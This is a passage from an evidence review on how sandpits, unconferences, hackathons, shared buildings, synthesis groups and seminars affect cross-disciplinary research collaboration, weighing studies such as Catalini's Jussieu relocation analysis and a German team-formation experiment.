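In a sandpit, the organiser has less say over individual conversations and much more over who attends. EPSRC has run these workshops since 2004 as part of its *IDEAS Factory* programme, according to the programme's brochure. EPSRC notes that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA have since adopted similar methods. NSF calls its version an ideas lab. EPSRC was preparing another sandpit in November 2025 (EPSRC, 2025).

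Unusually for a research funder, EPSRC doesn't require applicants to know anything about the problem in advance. It looks for people who can work in a team, explain their research to non-experts and come up with original ideas across disciplines. In the University of Glasgow's *The Sandpit Experience*, a participant recalls filling in a simple form with questions about teamwork and multidisciplinary experience but none about specialist knowledge. The instructions suggested that psychologists would help with the selection.

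Participants spend the first part of the week trying to understand the problem, with help from people who deal with it in practice, such as officials or representatives of industry or charities. They may also visit sites, draw cartoon strips or spend an evening learning to play a musical instrument. They then form small groups around the ideas that emerge and look for others with the skills they lack. The groups pitch their ideas to the mentors, rework them and pitch them again.

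At the end of the week, the groups present their projects. At an ideas lab described in the Computing Research Association's article *Ideas Lab* (2014), each team gave a ten-minute final pitch. The money can go to one large project, several small ones or just a few visits. For the lab on engineering education announced in NSF's *Ideas Lab* (2023), NSF set aside $3 million for up to three projects.

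The case for sandpits is that people from distant fields need more than a 30-minute conversation. Over five days, a mathematician and a nurse have time to give up on a first idea that doesn't work and find a better one. The people who judge the projects have also watched the teams develop them, so a team doesn't have to convince an outside panel that its odd combination of members makes sense. The obvious drawback is that a sandpit takes a full week from up to 30 people and about six months of preparation by the director.

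Evaluations of sandpits have been favourable, but none shows what would have happened without the event. EPSRC quotes an independent panel that found "a universally positive impact for those attending" and credited sandpits with creating lasting research communities. EPSRC gives no figures to support these findings.

A more detailed study comes from Norway, where the national research council held its first sandpit in 2014. Maxwell and Benneworth (2018), in *The construction of new scientific norms for solving Grand Challenges*, interviewed the research council and scientists from the five projects that the event funded. They concluded that the sandpit seemed to have changed how individual scientists thought about research, especially their long-term beliefs, and that the method can be useful when organisers manage it well. But these scientists had good reason to speak well of an event that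 funded them, and participants whose ideas were not funded might have described it differently.

The best figures come from a smaller version run by Circle U., an alliance of nine European universities. The alliance gathered about 20 researchers in Belgium for two days in 2022 and again in 2023, with no set theme. The participants had never met and ranged from doctoral students to professors, in fields as different as mathematics, literature and architecture. Soriano Redondo (2024), in *Fostering interdisciplinary collaboration*, reports that 14 of the 19 participants in 2023 formed collaborations during the event. Together they wrote four proposals, three of which won seed money from Circle U. itself.

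Since the participants were strangers, few if any of these partnerships would have existed without the event, though some may have taken the place of projects the participants would have done with other people. Soriano Redondo had no long-term results yet. She also works at King's College London, a member of the alliance, so her evaluation is not fully independent.

A better evaluation would not be hard to design. EPSRC and Circle U. both choose participants from a pool of applicants, so they could compare the later work of people who only just got a place with that of people who only just missed one.

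### The digital twin meeting

The digital twin meeting of 2024 applied some of the same ideas to a much larger group. A biomedical digital twin is a computer model that represents a biological system, such as a patient, and predicts how it will behave. Building one takes clinicians, modellers, engineers and data specialists, who rarely work in the same department. More than ten US federal agencies organised the three-day meeting, held partly online, for over 200 people who wanted to build such models.

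Bennett and Xiao (2026), in *Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design*, describe how the meeting worked. The first day began with short talks and discussions to give everyone the same definition of a digital twin. Participants then posted ideas on boards, and by the evening they had suggested 12 possible teams. Anyone could lead a team or join one. On the second day, between team meetings, participants attended talks and worked in other groups on how to judge a digital twin. On the third day, 11 teams pitched their projects, and the audience assessed them using criteria the participants had written.

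At this meeting, the organisers only partly decided who met whom. They set the tasks, timetable and templates, but participants chose their own teams, as they would at an unconference. This suggests that organisers can control the stages of a conversation without controlling who takes part.

However, there was no control group, so nobody knows how many teams would have formed at an ordinary conference with the same 200 people. The account also comes from two people with an interest in the result, since Bennett designed the meeting and Xiao led one of the teams. They follow only Xiao's team in detail. It applied unsuccessfully for a large grant about six months later, although Xiao won a fellowship in a related field. More than a year after the meeting, the team was still in touch and recruiting members. Several other teams said they meant to continue, but Bennett and Xiao do not report whether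 they did.

### Whether the money does the work

Harvard, Scialog, EPSRC, NSF and Circle U. all offered participants money. A sceptic could argue that the money caused the collaborations, and that a funder would get just as many by announcing a grant for joint projects without holding a meeting.

Money can't explain the difference at Harvard between people who shared a room and people who didn't, because both groups could apply for the same grants, under the same rules and by the same deadline. The comparison with alternative schedules at Scialog also holds the money constant. In both cases, meeting someone made a joint application more likely than it was with the grant alone.

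Two-thirds of the Harvard applications included only one person from the symposium, who had found a partner elsewhere. Some of these partners were probably existing colleagues. A call for joint grant proposals without a meeting would presumably attract many such teams. That is fine if the funder just wants good projects, but it does little for researchers who don't yet know anyone in the other field.

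But the grouping may work only because of the money. At Harvard, everyone arrived with a project in mind and needed at least one partner to apply. Without the $50,000 and the deadline, the same 90 minutes might have led only to pleasant conversations. *Catalyzing collaborations* similarly warns that chance meetings around a coffee machine may not have the same effect as conversations between people who have been promised a chance of funding.

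Lane and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that money may attract people at first, but that the effects of such events are broader and last longer. Their data only partly support this. Over the six years after the symposium, same-room pairs did not publish more papers together on average than other pairs, although some kinds of pair did. One reason may be that most applicants got no money, since about 175 applications competed for the 15 larger grants, and a team that formed to win a grant has little reason to stay together after losing.

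The evidence from meetings without prize money is also unclear. Sharing a session at the political science conferences had no detectable effect on later co-authorship, but people there mostly listened to talks. Bennett and Xiao mention no prize for the best pitch at the digital twin meeting, and 11 teams still reached the final day. That shows people will form teams without competing for a grant, at least for three days.

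To separate the effect of assigning groups from the effect of seed money, a funder would have to vary both. It could hold several similar meetings, assign groups at half of them, and announce seed money at half of the meetings with assigned groups and half of those without. It would also need to count joint papers a few years later rather than joint applications, which a grant competition produces almost by definition. No published study has done this, so organisers without money to give away should not expect to match the results from Harvard or Scialog.

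## The case for letting participants choose

An organiser who assigns groups usually works from forms that people filled in weeks earlier. Participants know things that the forms leave out, such as which problem they are stuck on this month and whose work they already follow. Advocates of unconferences conclude that participants should propose the sessions themselves and decide on the spot which ones to attend.

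Participants can also act immediately on what they learn. If two groups discover in a morning conversation that they are stuck on the same problem, they can hold a joint session that afternoon. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes a series of cross-disciplinary research hackathons, short events where small teams work intensively on projects. Participants often changed the plan, typically so that a team making progress could continue instead of starting something new.

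The other argument is that people are more committed to a session they chose. Someone who proposes a session has to turn up and lead it, and the people who join have chosen it over everything else on offer. Members of an assigned group may wish they were elsewhere, and so may not put in the months of effort a collaboration needs after the meeting ends.

### How an Open Space meeting runs

Many unconferences use some version of Open Space Technology, a method the American consultant Harrison Owen developed in the 1980s. In *Open Space Technology*, Owen (1992) recalls spending a year organising a conference for 250 people, after which everyone agreed that the useful part had been the coffee breaks. He wanted a meeting made up almost entirely of such breaks. He remembered a village in Liberia where 500 people had run a four-day celebration without any planning committee that he could see. He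 borrowed the circle, the notice board and the market place from village life.

Owen (2008) gives leaders a script in *A Brief User's Guide to Open Space Technology*. Participants sit in a circle in a room with a long blank wall that will hold the agenda. The leader announces a theme and asks anyone who cares about a related issue to write a short title on a sheet of paper, read it out and tape it to the wall. Whoever posts an issue must convene the discussion and record the results.

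The conveners then pick a time and place, and everyone else signs up for as many sessions as they like. If two sessions clash, people can ask the conveners to merge them or move one. According to Owen, groups as large as 400 regularly plan a meeting lasting several days this way in less than an hour. The leader then leaves the room, if only briefly, to show that the participants are in charge.

Owen's one law, the "Law of Two Feet", is that anyone who has nothing more to contribute to a session should say so politely and go somewhere more useful. A session ends when the discussion does, even if an hour remains on the timetable. Food and coffee stay out for hours so that lunch doesn't interrupt a good conversation. At the end everyone returns to the circle, and those who want to can say what they plan to do next.

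Owen recommends at least five hours for all this, and two or three days if the group needs to reach firm conclusions. He warns against making anyone attend, and against using the method when people already know exactly what to do.

His evidence that it works consists mostly of anecdotes. In one, 225 tribal, federal and state representatives met to discuss road building on tribal and public lands. They set up 52 working groups and wrote about 150 pages of proceedings in 36 hours. In another, 420 teachers, administrators and school board members ran 85 workshops in a day and rated the event 9.3 out of 10 on average. These cases show that a large and divided group can organise itself quickly, but not whether the participants went on to work together or whether a conventional programme would have done worse.

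The Law of Two Feet may also have a drawback when people come from different fields. A biologist might need half an hour to realise that a statistician's session concerns her own problem, but the rule encourages her to leave after ten minutes. People also cannot propose a session on a method they have never heard of. In the study of conference timetables, people got useful ideas from talks they had not marked as interesting, so their lists of interests were incomplete.

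### An experiment on choosing topics and teammates

The best evidence on whether people do better work when they choose comes from an experiment with 939 students on an 11-week entrepreneurship course at a German university (Boss, Dahlander and colleagues, 2023, *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*). The students worked in 310 teams, nearly all of three people. A random draw decided whether they could choose their teammates, their business idea, both or neither. Three experienced entrepreneurs or investors rated each team's business proposal without knowing who had written it.

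The table shows how much better each group did than teams that chose neither, in standard deviations averaged over six ratings such as novelty and likelihood of success. The adjusted figures allow for differences between mentors, raters and years. The unadjusted figures are calculated from the simple averages that Boss and colleagues report.

| What the students chose | Adjusted gain | Unadjusted gain |
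|---|---|---|
| Idea only | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Teammates only | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Teams that chose their idea but not their teammates did best on both measures. The benefit of choosing only teammates depends heavily on the adjustments, and the gain from choosing both was not statistically significant.

The chosen ideas do not seem to have been inherently better than the assigned ones. Boss and colleagues asked online raters to compare short descriptions of 15 chosen and 15 assigned ideas and found no significant difference. Students may instead have worked harder on ideas they had picked, as advocates of unconferences would predict, but Boss and colleagues could not measure motivation reliably. A better fit with the team's interests and skills explained only about 15% of the gain.

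One drawback of letting students choose their teammates was that their teams were less mixed by gender and subject. The students had about 30 minutes to form teams, and a bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to someone new, but they tended to pick people they had already wanted to work with. The lack of diversity explained little of the weaker performance of teams that chose both their idea and their teammates, so Boss and colleagues suspect that these teams became overconfident.

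An unconference normally lets people choose both their partners and their topic, which in this experiment was not clearly better than choosing neither. But researchers know far more than students do about their own field and what they need from a partner. They also have to keep working together without a course that requires it, so liking each other may matter more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for letting groups choose their topic than against letting researchers choose their partners.

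### Whom people meet when nobody assigns them

People who intend to meet strangers may still end up talking to their friends. Ingram and Morris (2007), in *Do people mix at mixers?*, tested this at a party for business executives who were studying part-time at an American university. A week before the party, the guests reported whether they knew and liked each of the others. When they arrived, 95% reported that their most important goal was some form of meeting new people, rather than strengthening existing relationships.

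For the next 80 minutes, 92 guests wore badges that recorded their encounters. An encounter counted when two people repeatedly faced each other within about 2.4 metres over at least a minute. The average guest had 14 encounters, about half of them with friends. Since friends made up a third of the room, guests met roughly 23% of their friends and 11% of the strangers. After adjusting for other influences, Ingram and Morris found that two people who liked each other were twice as likely to meet at any given moment as two strangers, and more than three times as likely if they liked each other a lot.

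The guests did not behave as they had intended, though meeting seven new people in 80 minutes is hardly a failure. Time with friends may also be useful. Columbia Business School, where both researchers worked, reports that guests valued the chance to strengthen existing relationships. In the Harvard study, previous co-authors were far more likely than other pairs to apply for a grant together.

The guests were much better at meeting people unlike themselves. Overall, they were no more likely to meet someone of the same sex, race, type of job or educational background than someone different, although they were more likely to join a conversation that already included someone of their own race. People who did the same type of job even had shorter conversations with each other. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to mix disciplines. But researchers' friends mostly come from their own field,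 so a preference for friends can keep researchers within their discipline even if they have nothing against outsiders.

Ingram and Morris did not measure what came of these encounters. Long afterwards they spoke to two of the guests, who had had no further contact with most of the strangers they met, although one had made a good friend there. The study also covered only one party, where everyone was on the same degree programme and nobody needed a research partner.

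The badge study of the two Cologne conferences is closer to academic life. Génois and colleagues had contact data for 138 people at one and 262 at the other. Disciplines mixed well overall, but social scientists and computer scientists had less contact than average with each other. Physicists had a lot of contact with both groups, so they may have been able to introduce one to the other.

Participants had a slight tendency to talk to people with the same native language, but it was not always statistically significant. They may have found it easier to talk in that language, or people from the same country may already have known each other. The study can't separate these explanations because, unlike Ingram and Morris's, it had no record of who knew whom beforehand.

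Professors met fewer people than other participants did and spent less time with each, even though they were at the conference for just as long. Génois and colleagues suggest that junior researchers need new contacts for their careers, while professors already have theirs. Whatever the reason, coffee breaks are an unreliable way for a doctoral student to find a senior collaborator.

Fewer than half of the pairs who had contact on the first day had contact again on the second, and those who had spent longer together were more likely to meet again. This looks like what advocates of free choice describe, with people trying many conversations and returning to the best ones. But the badge data can't show whether people dropped the least useful contacts or the ones who happened to be standing further away.

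### What follows unconferences and hackathons

Most evaluations of unconferences record what participants thought of the event. *Utilizing the Un-Meeting model to advance innovative translational and team science* is one of the few with a follow-up. It covers an unconference for American medical researchers, and 40 of the 97 attendees surveyed replied. Thirty-eight had made new connections, including 33 who had connected with people in other fields, and 31 had developed new research ideas. Seven planned grant applications and four planned joint papers. Six months later, 26 people replied to a second survey, and two said they were working on a joint paper or funding application because of the meeting.

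Surveys like this can show that people made contact. Even if no one who skipped the first survey met anyone new, a third of the attendees made a connection outside their field. The second survey also shows that people can plan much more joint work than they carry out, although some projects may have needed more than six months. Without a comparison group, it can't show how much of the joint work was due to the meeting. In *Building Relationships, Forming Collaborations*, a report on a healthcare unconference, most of the 30 people who answered a survey after the event reported new connections, which again is evidence only of contact.

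*Raising the BarCamp* collects the experience of people who ran BarCamps, a type of unconference. They found the networking excellent, but only some events led to lasting collaboration. One group that met over several years kept working on shared problems between events. Follow-up was much less effective when participants had little in common, which, if generally true, is a particular problem for cross-disciplinary meetings.

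Research hackathons may do better, because participants start working together on the spot. *Science hackathons for developing interdisciplinary research and collaborations* (Groen and Calderhead, 2015) describes an event in an English village where 22 early-career researchers worked on five projects for two and a half days. About ten months later, the teams had a paper and a book chapter under review, a second paper at the pre-submission enquiry stage, another draft nearly finished and a published software package that they were still maintaining. This was a lot for 22 people, but Groen and Calderhead organised the event and did not test their judgement that the participants "would not otherwise have engaged with one another". *Hack Weeks as a model for Data Science Education and Collaboration* (Huppenkothen and Arendt, 2017) also concludes that such events encourage collaboration, but Huppenkothen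 and Arendt had likewise helped to create the format they were assessing.

Enthusiasm at the end of a hackathon is a poor predictor of whether a team will continue its project. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) includes a case study of five teams at a Microsoft hackathon. About 70% of the participants wanted to continue their project, and the same share wanted to keep working with their team. Two of the five projects were due to continue, but without any of their original members, although one team leader was trying to stay involved. Academics may do better because they have more freedom than employees to pursue side projects. Still, the planning guide *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) warns that participants' interest often fades quickly and that prizes help only for a short time.

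Researchers can also follow up by tracing what a team made. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (2021) used a database of public software to see whether anyone reused code from hackathon projects. This method doesn't rely on people's memories, but it measures the spread of ideas rather than collaboration, because a stranger can reuse code without contacting the people who wrote it.

### Assigning the first sessions and opening the rest

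Organisers can combine assignment with choice. They could put people from different fields into small groups on the first morning, then let everyone propose sessions in the afternoon. By then, participants would have met some strangers and have a better idea of what to propose. The organisers of *Brainhack Rome 2025*, a project-based meeting of 34 brain researchers, say that people naturally work with local contacts and those who share their background, a problem that the assigned groups might reduce.

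The benefit could extend beyond the assigned groups. At the party, two guests were about 8% more likely to meet for each earlier conversation partner they had in common, though this correlation may have other causes. Starting with the assigned sessions also makes sense because attendees at the Cologne conferences met fewer people as the days went on.

Researchers have tested parts of this design. At Scialog, time in assigned small groups affected which teams participants later chose to form. In the German experiment, assigned teams did best when they could choose their own idea. However, those students had to stay in their teams, whereas people at a mixed event could leave theirs after lunch. Neither study compared a meeting that began with assigned groups with one that was open throughout, so it remains a reasonable guess that adding an assigned morning would improve an unconference.

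Groen and Calderhead's hackathon combined the two approaches in the opposite order. Participants proposed projects before the event, and a committee selected some of the projects and matched people to them by skill. This gives each proposer a strong reason to continue and brings in skills that the proposer's friends may lack. But the other team members are working on someone else's idea, which the German results suggest could make them less committed.

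## The case for repeated contact: seminars, working groups and shared buildings

Participants often leave a hackathon or sandpit with plans that they drop within a few months. People who favour repeated contact think this happens because a single event is too short, however well the organisers run it.

Researchers need time to learn some of what they want to know about a partner from another field. An ecologist can't tell at a workshop whether a statistician who promises to look at her data will do it. If they see each other every fortnight, she will know within a month or two. Differences in vocabulary take longer to resolve than people expect, because they may not notice that they mean different things by the same word. A physicist uses "model" to mean a set of equations, while a biologist may mean a mouse. Standards of evidence probably take longest to learn, since people pick them up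 mostly by watching members of the other field criticise each other's work.

Repeated contact also helps when researchers don't need each other's expertise until months after they first meet. If a chemist meets an imaging expert in October but doesn't need any imaging until March, they may have forgotten each other by then, but the chemist can still ask an imaging expert who works down the corridor.

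The economist Robert Solow planned a career in statistics and econometrics until he began talking regularly with Paul Samuelson, whose office was nearby. Those conversations drew him towards mainstream economics. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, quotes Solow as saying that the office's location had "a major influence" on his career.

Some evidence on single events fits this argument. At Harvard, sharing a room led to more joint grant applications but not, on average, to more joint papers, though papers may also have failed to increase because most teams received no funding. A better test would follow people who start seeing each other every day for reasons unrelated to their research.

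### The laboratories that asbestos moved

In 1996, the French government banned asbestos from public buildings after a report on how it causes cancer. The Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie, contained a lot of it. From 1997, a separate public body emptied and cleaned the campus one part at a time, moving laboratories in five large waves over 17 years. The laboratories often had to move at short notice, with little say in where they went.

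After the moves, many Jussieu laboratories had neighbours they had not chosen. Universities normally put laboratories together because they already have something in common, so one would expect neighbours to collaborate more even if proximity had no effect. Before the moves, Jussieu laboratories in the same building were indeed far more likely to collaborate than those in different buildings.

Catalini reconstructed each laboratory's location over time and matched the locations to 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010. Two laboratories counted as collaborating if they published a paper together, which 0.4% of pairs did in a given year. The moves brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248. Catalini used difference-in-differences to compare these pairs with the other pairs.

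Moving into the same building raised a pair's chance of collaborating in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). Catalini describes this as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely, apparently by dividing the increase by the average rate for all pairs. In a different model, limited to pairs that collaborated at some point, moving into the same building led to an estimated 2.5 times as many joint papers (interval 1.4 to 4.3).

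The effect is large in relative terms, but collaboration between laboratories remained rare. If all 383 pairs had been neighbours at the same time, the estimate would imply only five or six extra pairs collaborating each year.

These laboratories were on average only 170 metres apart, about a two-minute walk, yet being in the same building still made a difference. Where Catalini knew which floor each laboratory was on, sharing a floor as well as a building had roughly twice the effect.

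Collaboration didn't begin to rise until at least two years after a move. Some of that delay is the time it takes to do research and publish it, but because of the delay, anyone who evaluated the new arrangement after a year would have concluded that it had failed. Collaboration also didn't rise before the moves, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to be placed next to partners they already had in mind.

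The increase seemed to come mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics. The chance of collaborating rose by 1.8 points among pairs with little overlap in their keywords, compared with 0.6 among pairs with more overlap. Catalini takes this as a sign that sharing a building helps people find partners they would not otherwise have known about. That may be right, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

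The moves were also not random. The public body started with laboratories that were easy to move, such as mathematics and computer science, and influential laboratories may sometimes have got the space they wanted. Even so, this study is the best evidence that long-term contact leads to joint research, because it follows pairs of laboratories for years after a move and counts published papers rather than plans or grant applications.

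### Quality, and what happened when neighbours moved apart

Catalini distinguishes the effort of finding a partner from what he calls execution costs, the time and effort of doing the work together. Neighbours can settle in five minutes a problem that might otherwise take a week of emails. This could improve joint papers, because people put more work into them, but it could also make some worse, because neighbours will start a marginal project that they would not cross the campus for.

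The citation data fit the first prediction better than the second. When two laboratories published together, being in the same building made them 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter of its field. Pairs in the same building may also have produced more papers in the least-cited quarter, but that increase was not statistically significant.

Catalini found no significant fall in the chance of collaboration between laboratories that had shared a building before the moves separated them. Clancy, an economist who writes about research on innovation, cites the study to argue that physical proximity matters a lot for starting a relationship and much less for keeping it going. If so, an organiser could pay for shared space for a few years and then let people go back to their own buildings.

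However, the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that moving together helps. The modelled effect of separation was a fall of about 36% in joint papers, with a 95% interval from a fall of two-thirds to a rise of almost a fifth. Separated laboratories also produced fewer highly cited papers together and gradually began to cite different literature. Their partnerships may have survived, but separation probably weakened them.

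### A limit of about 20 metres

A building can be so large that most of its occupants never meet. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) measured how far neighbours' influence extended in a shared US workspace for technology startups. The building had five floors and 207 rooms, and 251 startups rented an office there at some point between August 2014 and January 2017.

Managers filled empty offices from a waiting list, giving priority to technology companies and local firms, although *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the assignment as random. A lottery would be more convincing, but startups did not choose their neighbours, and Roche and colleagues found no sign that similar companies ended up closer together.

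Roche and colleagues measured the spread of ideas, not joint work. They used a database of the software behind websites to check whether a startup adopted a tool that another startup on its floor already used. Having an office within 20 metres' walk of the other startup raised the chance of adoption by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.7. Beyond that distance, startups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than startups on different floors.

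The average startup had 53 others on its floor, and about 28% of offices on a floor were within 20 metres of each other. By a rough calculation, each startup was close enough to about 15 others to learn from them. A hub with 200 tenants may work more like a dozen small groups than one community.

Kitchens and other common areas extended this range. According to NBER, startups 21 to 30 metres apart were more likely to adopt the same tools, by over four points, only if the route between them passed through a common area. This suggests that putting the coffee machine between groups that should know each other would be a cheap way to improve a hub.

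Being close made the most difference to startups that differed in both industry and type of customer. It raised their chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for startups that shared either one. One reason may be that similar companies hear about the same tools anyway.

About 250 people usually attended the lunch that the workspace also held every Friday. Roche and colleagues used the check-in records to see who came and who stood near whom in the queue. Startups with nearby offices were more likely to attend the same lunches. Startups learned the most from each other when they were different, had nearby offices and often attended the same lunches. But different startups were less likely to attend the same lunches. Startups also chose whether to come, so the lunch results could reflect how sociable or curious they already were.

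Researchers may not behave like startups. A joint paper can take two years, whereas choosing a website tool takes an afternoon, so researchers may be willing to walk further to meet a collaborator than to get advice on software. The 20-metre limit is probably a more reliable guide to casual conversation than to collaboration.

### How synthesis groups work

Few universities can move laboratories to see whether researchers start talking, but a synthesis group gives people repeated contact without requiring anyone to move. At NCEAS, the Californian ecology centre that started the format, a scientist writes a short proposal that states a research question and names the people needed to answer it. A scientific board then chooses among the proposals.

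A typical group has 6 to 20 members, according to *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*. Members may include government officials or conservation managers as well as researchers. Leaders choose people for their expertise, but also give some thought to whether they will work well together. The group meets at the centre several times over two or three years, for several days each time, and works remotely in between.

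Suppose a group wants to know whether fishing bans help fish stocks recover. At the first meeting, the biologists and economists discover that they mean different things by "recover". They agree on a definition, and someone spends the next few months recalculating the data to match. At the second meeting, they find that half the studies can't be compared, so they change the question. A one-off workshop would have ended before they found the second problem.

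The time away from normal work seems to matter too. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* notes that people who run these groups call it "island time" and that researchers have found it particularly good for creativity. Members are mostly volunteers interested in the problem, and the centre pays them no salary for the work. Researchers who watched NCEAS groups at work saw junior scientists talk to senior ones as equals. The researchers also saw groups switch rapidly between proposing and criticising ideas, and called this "peer review on the fly".

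Evaluations have found that groups with more contact produce more. *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (Hampton and Parker, 2011), which draws on ten years of research at NCEAS, found that face-to-face interaction was associated with more publications. Groups that included a scientist resident at the centre did better still. Having members from many institutions usually makes a team less productive, but at NCEAS it was associated with more papers. Participants also became more inclined to collaborate afterwards.

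However, cause and effect could run the other way. A group with promising results has more reason to meet again, and a group that has run out of ideas may cancel its last visit. A similar problem affects evidence on who should be in a group. *Gender-Heterogeneous Working Groups Produce Higher Quality Science* states its main conclusion in its title, but group leaders invited the members, and leaders who chose mixed groups may have differed from other leaders in other ways.

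*Do synthesis centers synthesize?* compared 1,526 papers from NCEAS and a similar centre for evolutionary biology with nearly 400,000 papers from related journals. The centres' papers had almost twice as many citations on average (83 against 43), and 12.7% of them were among the most-cited 5%, compared with 5.9% of the others. After adjustment for the number of authors, the journal and other characteristics, the centres' papers still had about two-thirds more citations.

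A computer analysis of titles, abstracts and keywords found that the synthesis groups' papers covered only slightly more topics than those in the comparison group, with an average of 6.75 per paper compared with 6.18. These topics were, if anything, more closely related to each other. Synthesis groups seem to combine more parts of ecology and neighbouring fields rather than join fields that are far apart.

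None of this shows how much the repeated meetings contributed, because the boards picked the most promising proposals and papers that bring together existing data tend to attract many citations wherever people write them. Some centres also hold one-off meetings of up to about 30 scientists. A more direct test would compare the joint papers that follow those meetings with the output of the working groups, although centres use the two formats for different purposes.

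Synthesis groups are also not designed to help strangers find each other, because the leader has to know whom to invite. They do little for a researcher who doesn't yet know which other field could help, though they may make collaborations much easier to carry out.

### Small talk and shop talk

If repeated contact works partly by building trust, people shouldn't need to spend all of it discussing research. In *The power of social talk*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 30 researchers from fields such as psychology, medicine and computer science who took part in a training programme on mobile health, the use of phones and other portable devices in medicine. The programme ran for 15 days, spread between April and November 2023. Organisers divided the participants into six mixed teams, each with its own project.

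On seven occasions, two online and five in person, participants reported whom they had talked to. They sorted these conversations into talk about the project or training, talk about careers and future research, and small talk. They also rated how helpful each conversation had been on a scale from 1 to 4. Huang and colleagues then used a statistical model of how networks change to see which earlier conversations predicted later ones.

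Helpful small talk predicted every kind of later conversation. Each extra point on the helpfulness scale multiplied the odds of talking about the project next time by about 1.8, the odds of discussing careers and future research by 1.7, and the odds of more small talk by 1.9. Helpful talk about the project or future research had effects of similar size, but in the main model each predicted only more talk of the same kind.

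Small talk during the online phase predicted later conversations about careers and future research especially well. This may simply be because few people made small talk online, and those who did were already interested in each other.

The obvious explanation for all these results is that people who get on well tend to find their small talk helpful and later talk about everything else too. The model doesn't exclude this explanation, because nobody assigned people to make small talk. Participants were also more likely to talk to others from the same region and, in some kinds of conversation, to people of the same race or a similar age.

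More importantly, Huang and colleagues measured further conversations, not joint papers or grant applications. Their results show that talk about the weather and talk about research are connected, but not that more talk about the weather would lead to more talk about research. Still, an organiser can easily leave time for lunch.

### What a regular seminar adds

A seminar series is the easiest way to bring the same people together repeatedly, since a local one takes an hour a week and no travel. None of the studies above isolates its effect. The Jussieu and startup studies covered shared buildings, and the NCEAS evaluations covered intensive working groups. The Dagstuhl events are single residential meetings, despite being called seminars. Any claim that a weekly seminar leads to collaboration is therefore an inference from other formats.

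The evidence from conferences isn't very encouraging for a seminar series that consists only of talks. Sharing a session at the political science conferences had no detectable effect on co-authorship, although conference talks did help ideas spread in computer science. A seminar might do more because its audience comes back, but only if people get a chance to talk to each other.

Even with coffee afterwards, a seminar series gives each pair of regulars little time to talk. Suppose 30 regulars attend 40 seminars a year and stay for 15 minutes of coffee after each one. If they talk one to one and divide their time equally among the others, each pair will spend about 20 minutes together over the year. That is less than one half-hour small-group session at Scialog. In practice, most people will spend the coffee breaks with colleagues they already know.

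Also, a series provides repeated contact only if the same people keep coming. At the startup workspace, the average pair of companies overlapped at just 27% of the weekly lunches in 2016, no doubt partly because some companies were not tenants all year.

Stanisic, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Think BIG, Stay Connected* that around 2000, several Brisbane institutes ran their own seminar series, but immunologists found it hard to travel to them consistently. The national immunology meeting returned to the region only about once a decade. The Brisbane Immunology Group therefore started an annual meeting, which initially lasted a day and a half and was held at a retreat north of the city.

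The organisers kept the meeting short and cheap so that whole laboratories could come, including students. They drew the committee from several institutions so that the meeting would not belong to any one of them, and they left time for shared meals and beach cricket. Former students have since presented at the meeting, then helped organise it, and eventually led groups that send their own students.

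In interviews, organisers and participants credited the meeting with making local immunology more collaborative. Khanna says it led to shared students and grant funding. But he helped to write the article and describes the first retreat from experience, and the article doesn't compare the region with one that lacked such a meeting. It also covers only one discipline. The article usefully describes how to keep a meeting going for 25 years, but it doesn't establish how much research the meeting produced.

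### Selection, cost and closed circles

Hubs and working groups usually choose their members, which makes their achievements hard to interpret. A hub that admits only productive and sociable researchers will report many collaborations even if sharing a space has no effect. The Jussieu study largely avoids this problem, because the laboratories were already on the campus and the cleaning work determined which ones became neighbours. Its results may therefore be a better guide to the effect of shared space than any hub's annual report.

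Repeated contact is also expensive. The United States has spent about $150 million on synthesis centres, according to *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*. Repeated meetings take a lot of participants' time too. A group of 12 that meets four times, for four days each time, uses 192 person-days, the same as a two-day workshop for 96 people. But the group has only 66 pairs of participants, compared with 4,560 at the workshop.

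A working group is worth the time it takes if its leader has already found the right people. Otherwise, the organiser pays for many conversations among people who may have little to offer each other. It would make more sense to hold a workshop first, then fund repeated meetings for the few teams that form there.

Long-term neighbours may also become insular. Five or more years after moving into the same building, Jussieu laboratories were 20% more similar in the literature they cited, even when Catalini left out the papers they wrote together. This is consistent with learning from each other, but it also means they had less new to tell each other over time.

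During the moves, laboratories also did a smaller share of their work with other laboratories on campus. Joint work with neighbours increased, but joint work with laboratories in other buildings fell by more than twice as much. Catalini suspects that the moves gave laboratories worse neighbours than they would have chosen, so they worked more on their own. These figures are less reliable than the comparison of pairs, because other changes could have affected a laboratory while it was away from its original building. Still, they suggest that a hub can report many new partnerships among its members while those members work less with everyone else.

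If partnerships mostly survive when neighbours separate, a hub could move people's desks every few years to give everyone a new set of people within 20 metres. Moving them every year would be too often, since the collaborations at Jussieu took at least two years to appear. The hub might also lose some of its best joint papers, because the separated laboratories produced fewer highly cited ones.

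## Do meetings join different fields or similar people?

Most studies of meetings and shared buildings count every new partnership, including those between people who share the same training and topic. Their results apply to cross-disciplinary work only if contact also helps people with less in common. Otherwise, a meeting of surgeons and statisticians could produce many collaborations, nearly all between two surgeons or two statisticians.

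People from different fields know less about each other, so they have more to find out by meeting. But they may struggle to understand each other or to agree on a project that would help both their careers. Combining these arguments, Lane and colleagues hypothesize that two people gain most from meeting when they share enough knowledge to understand each other, but not so much that they have nothing new to offer each other.

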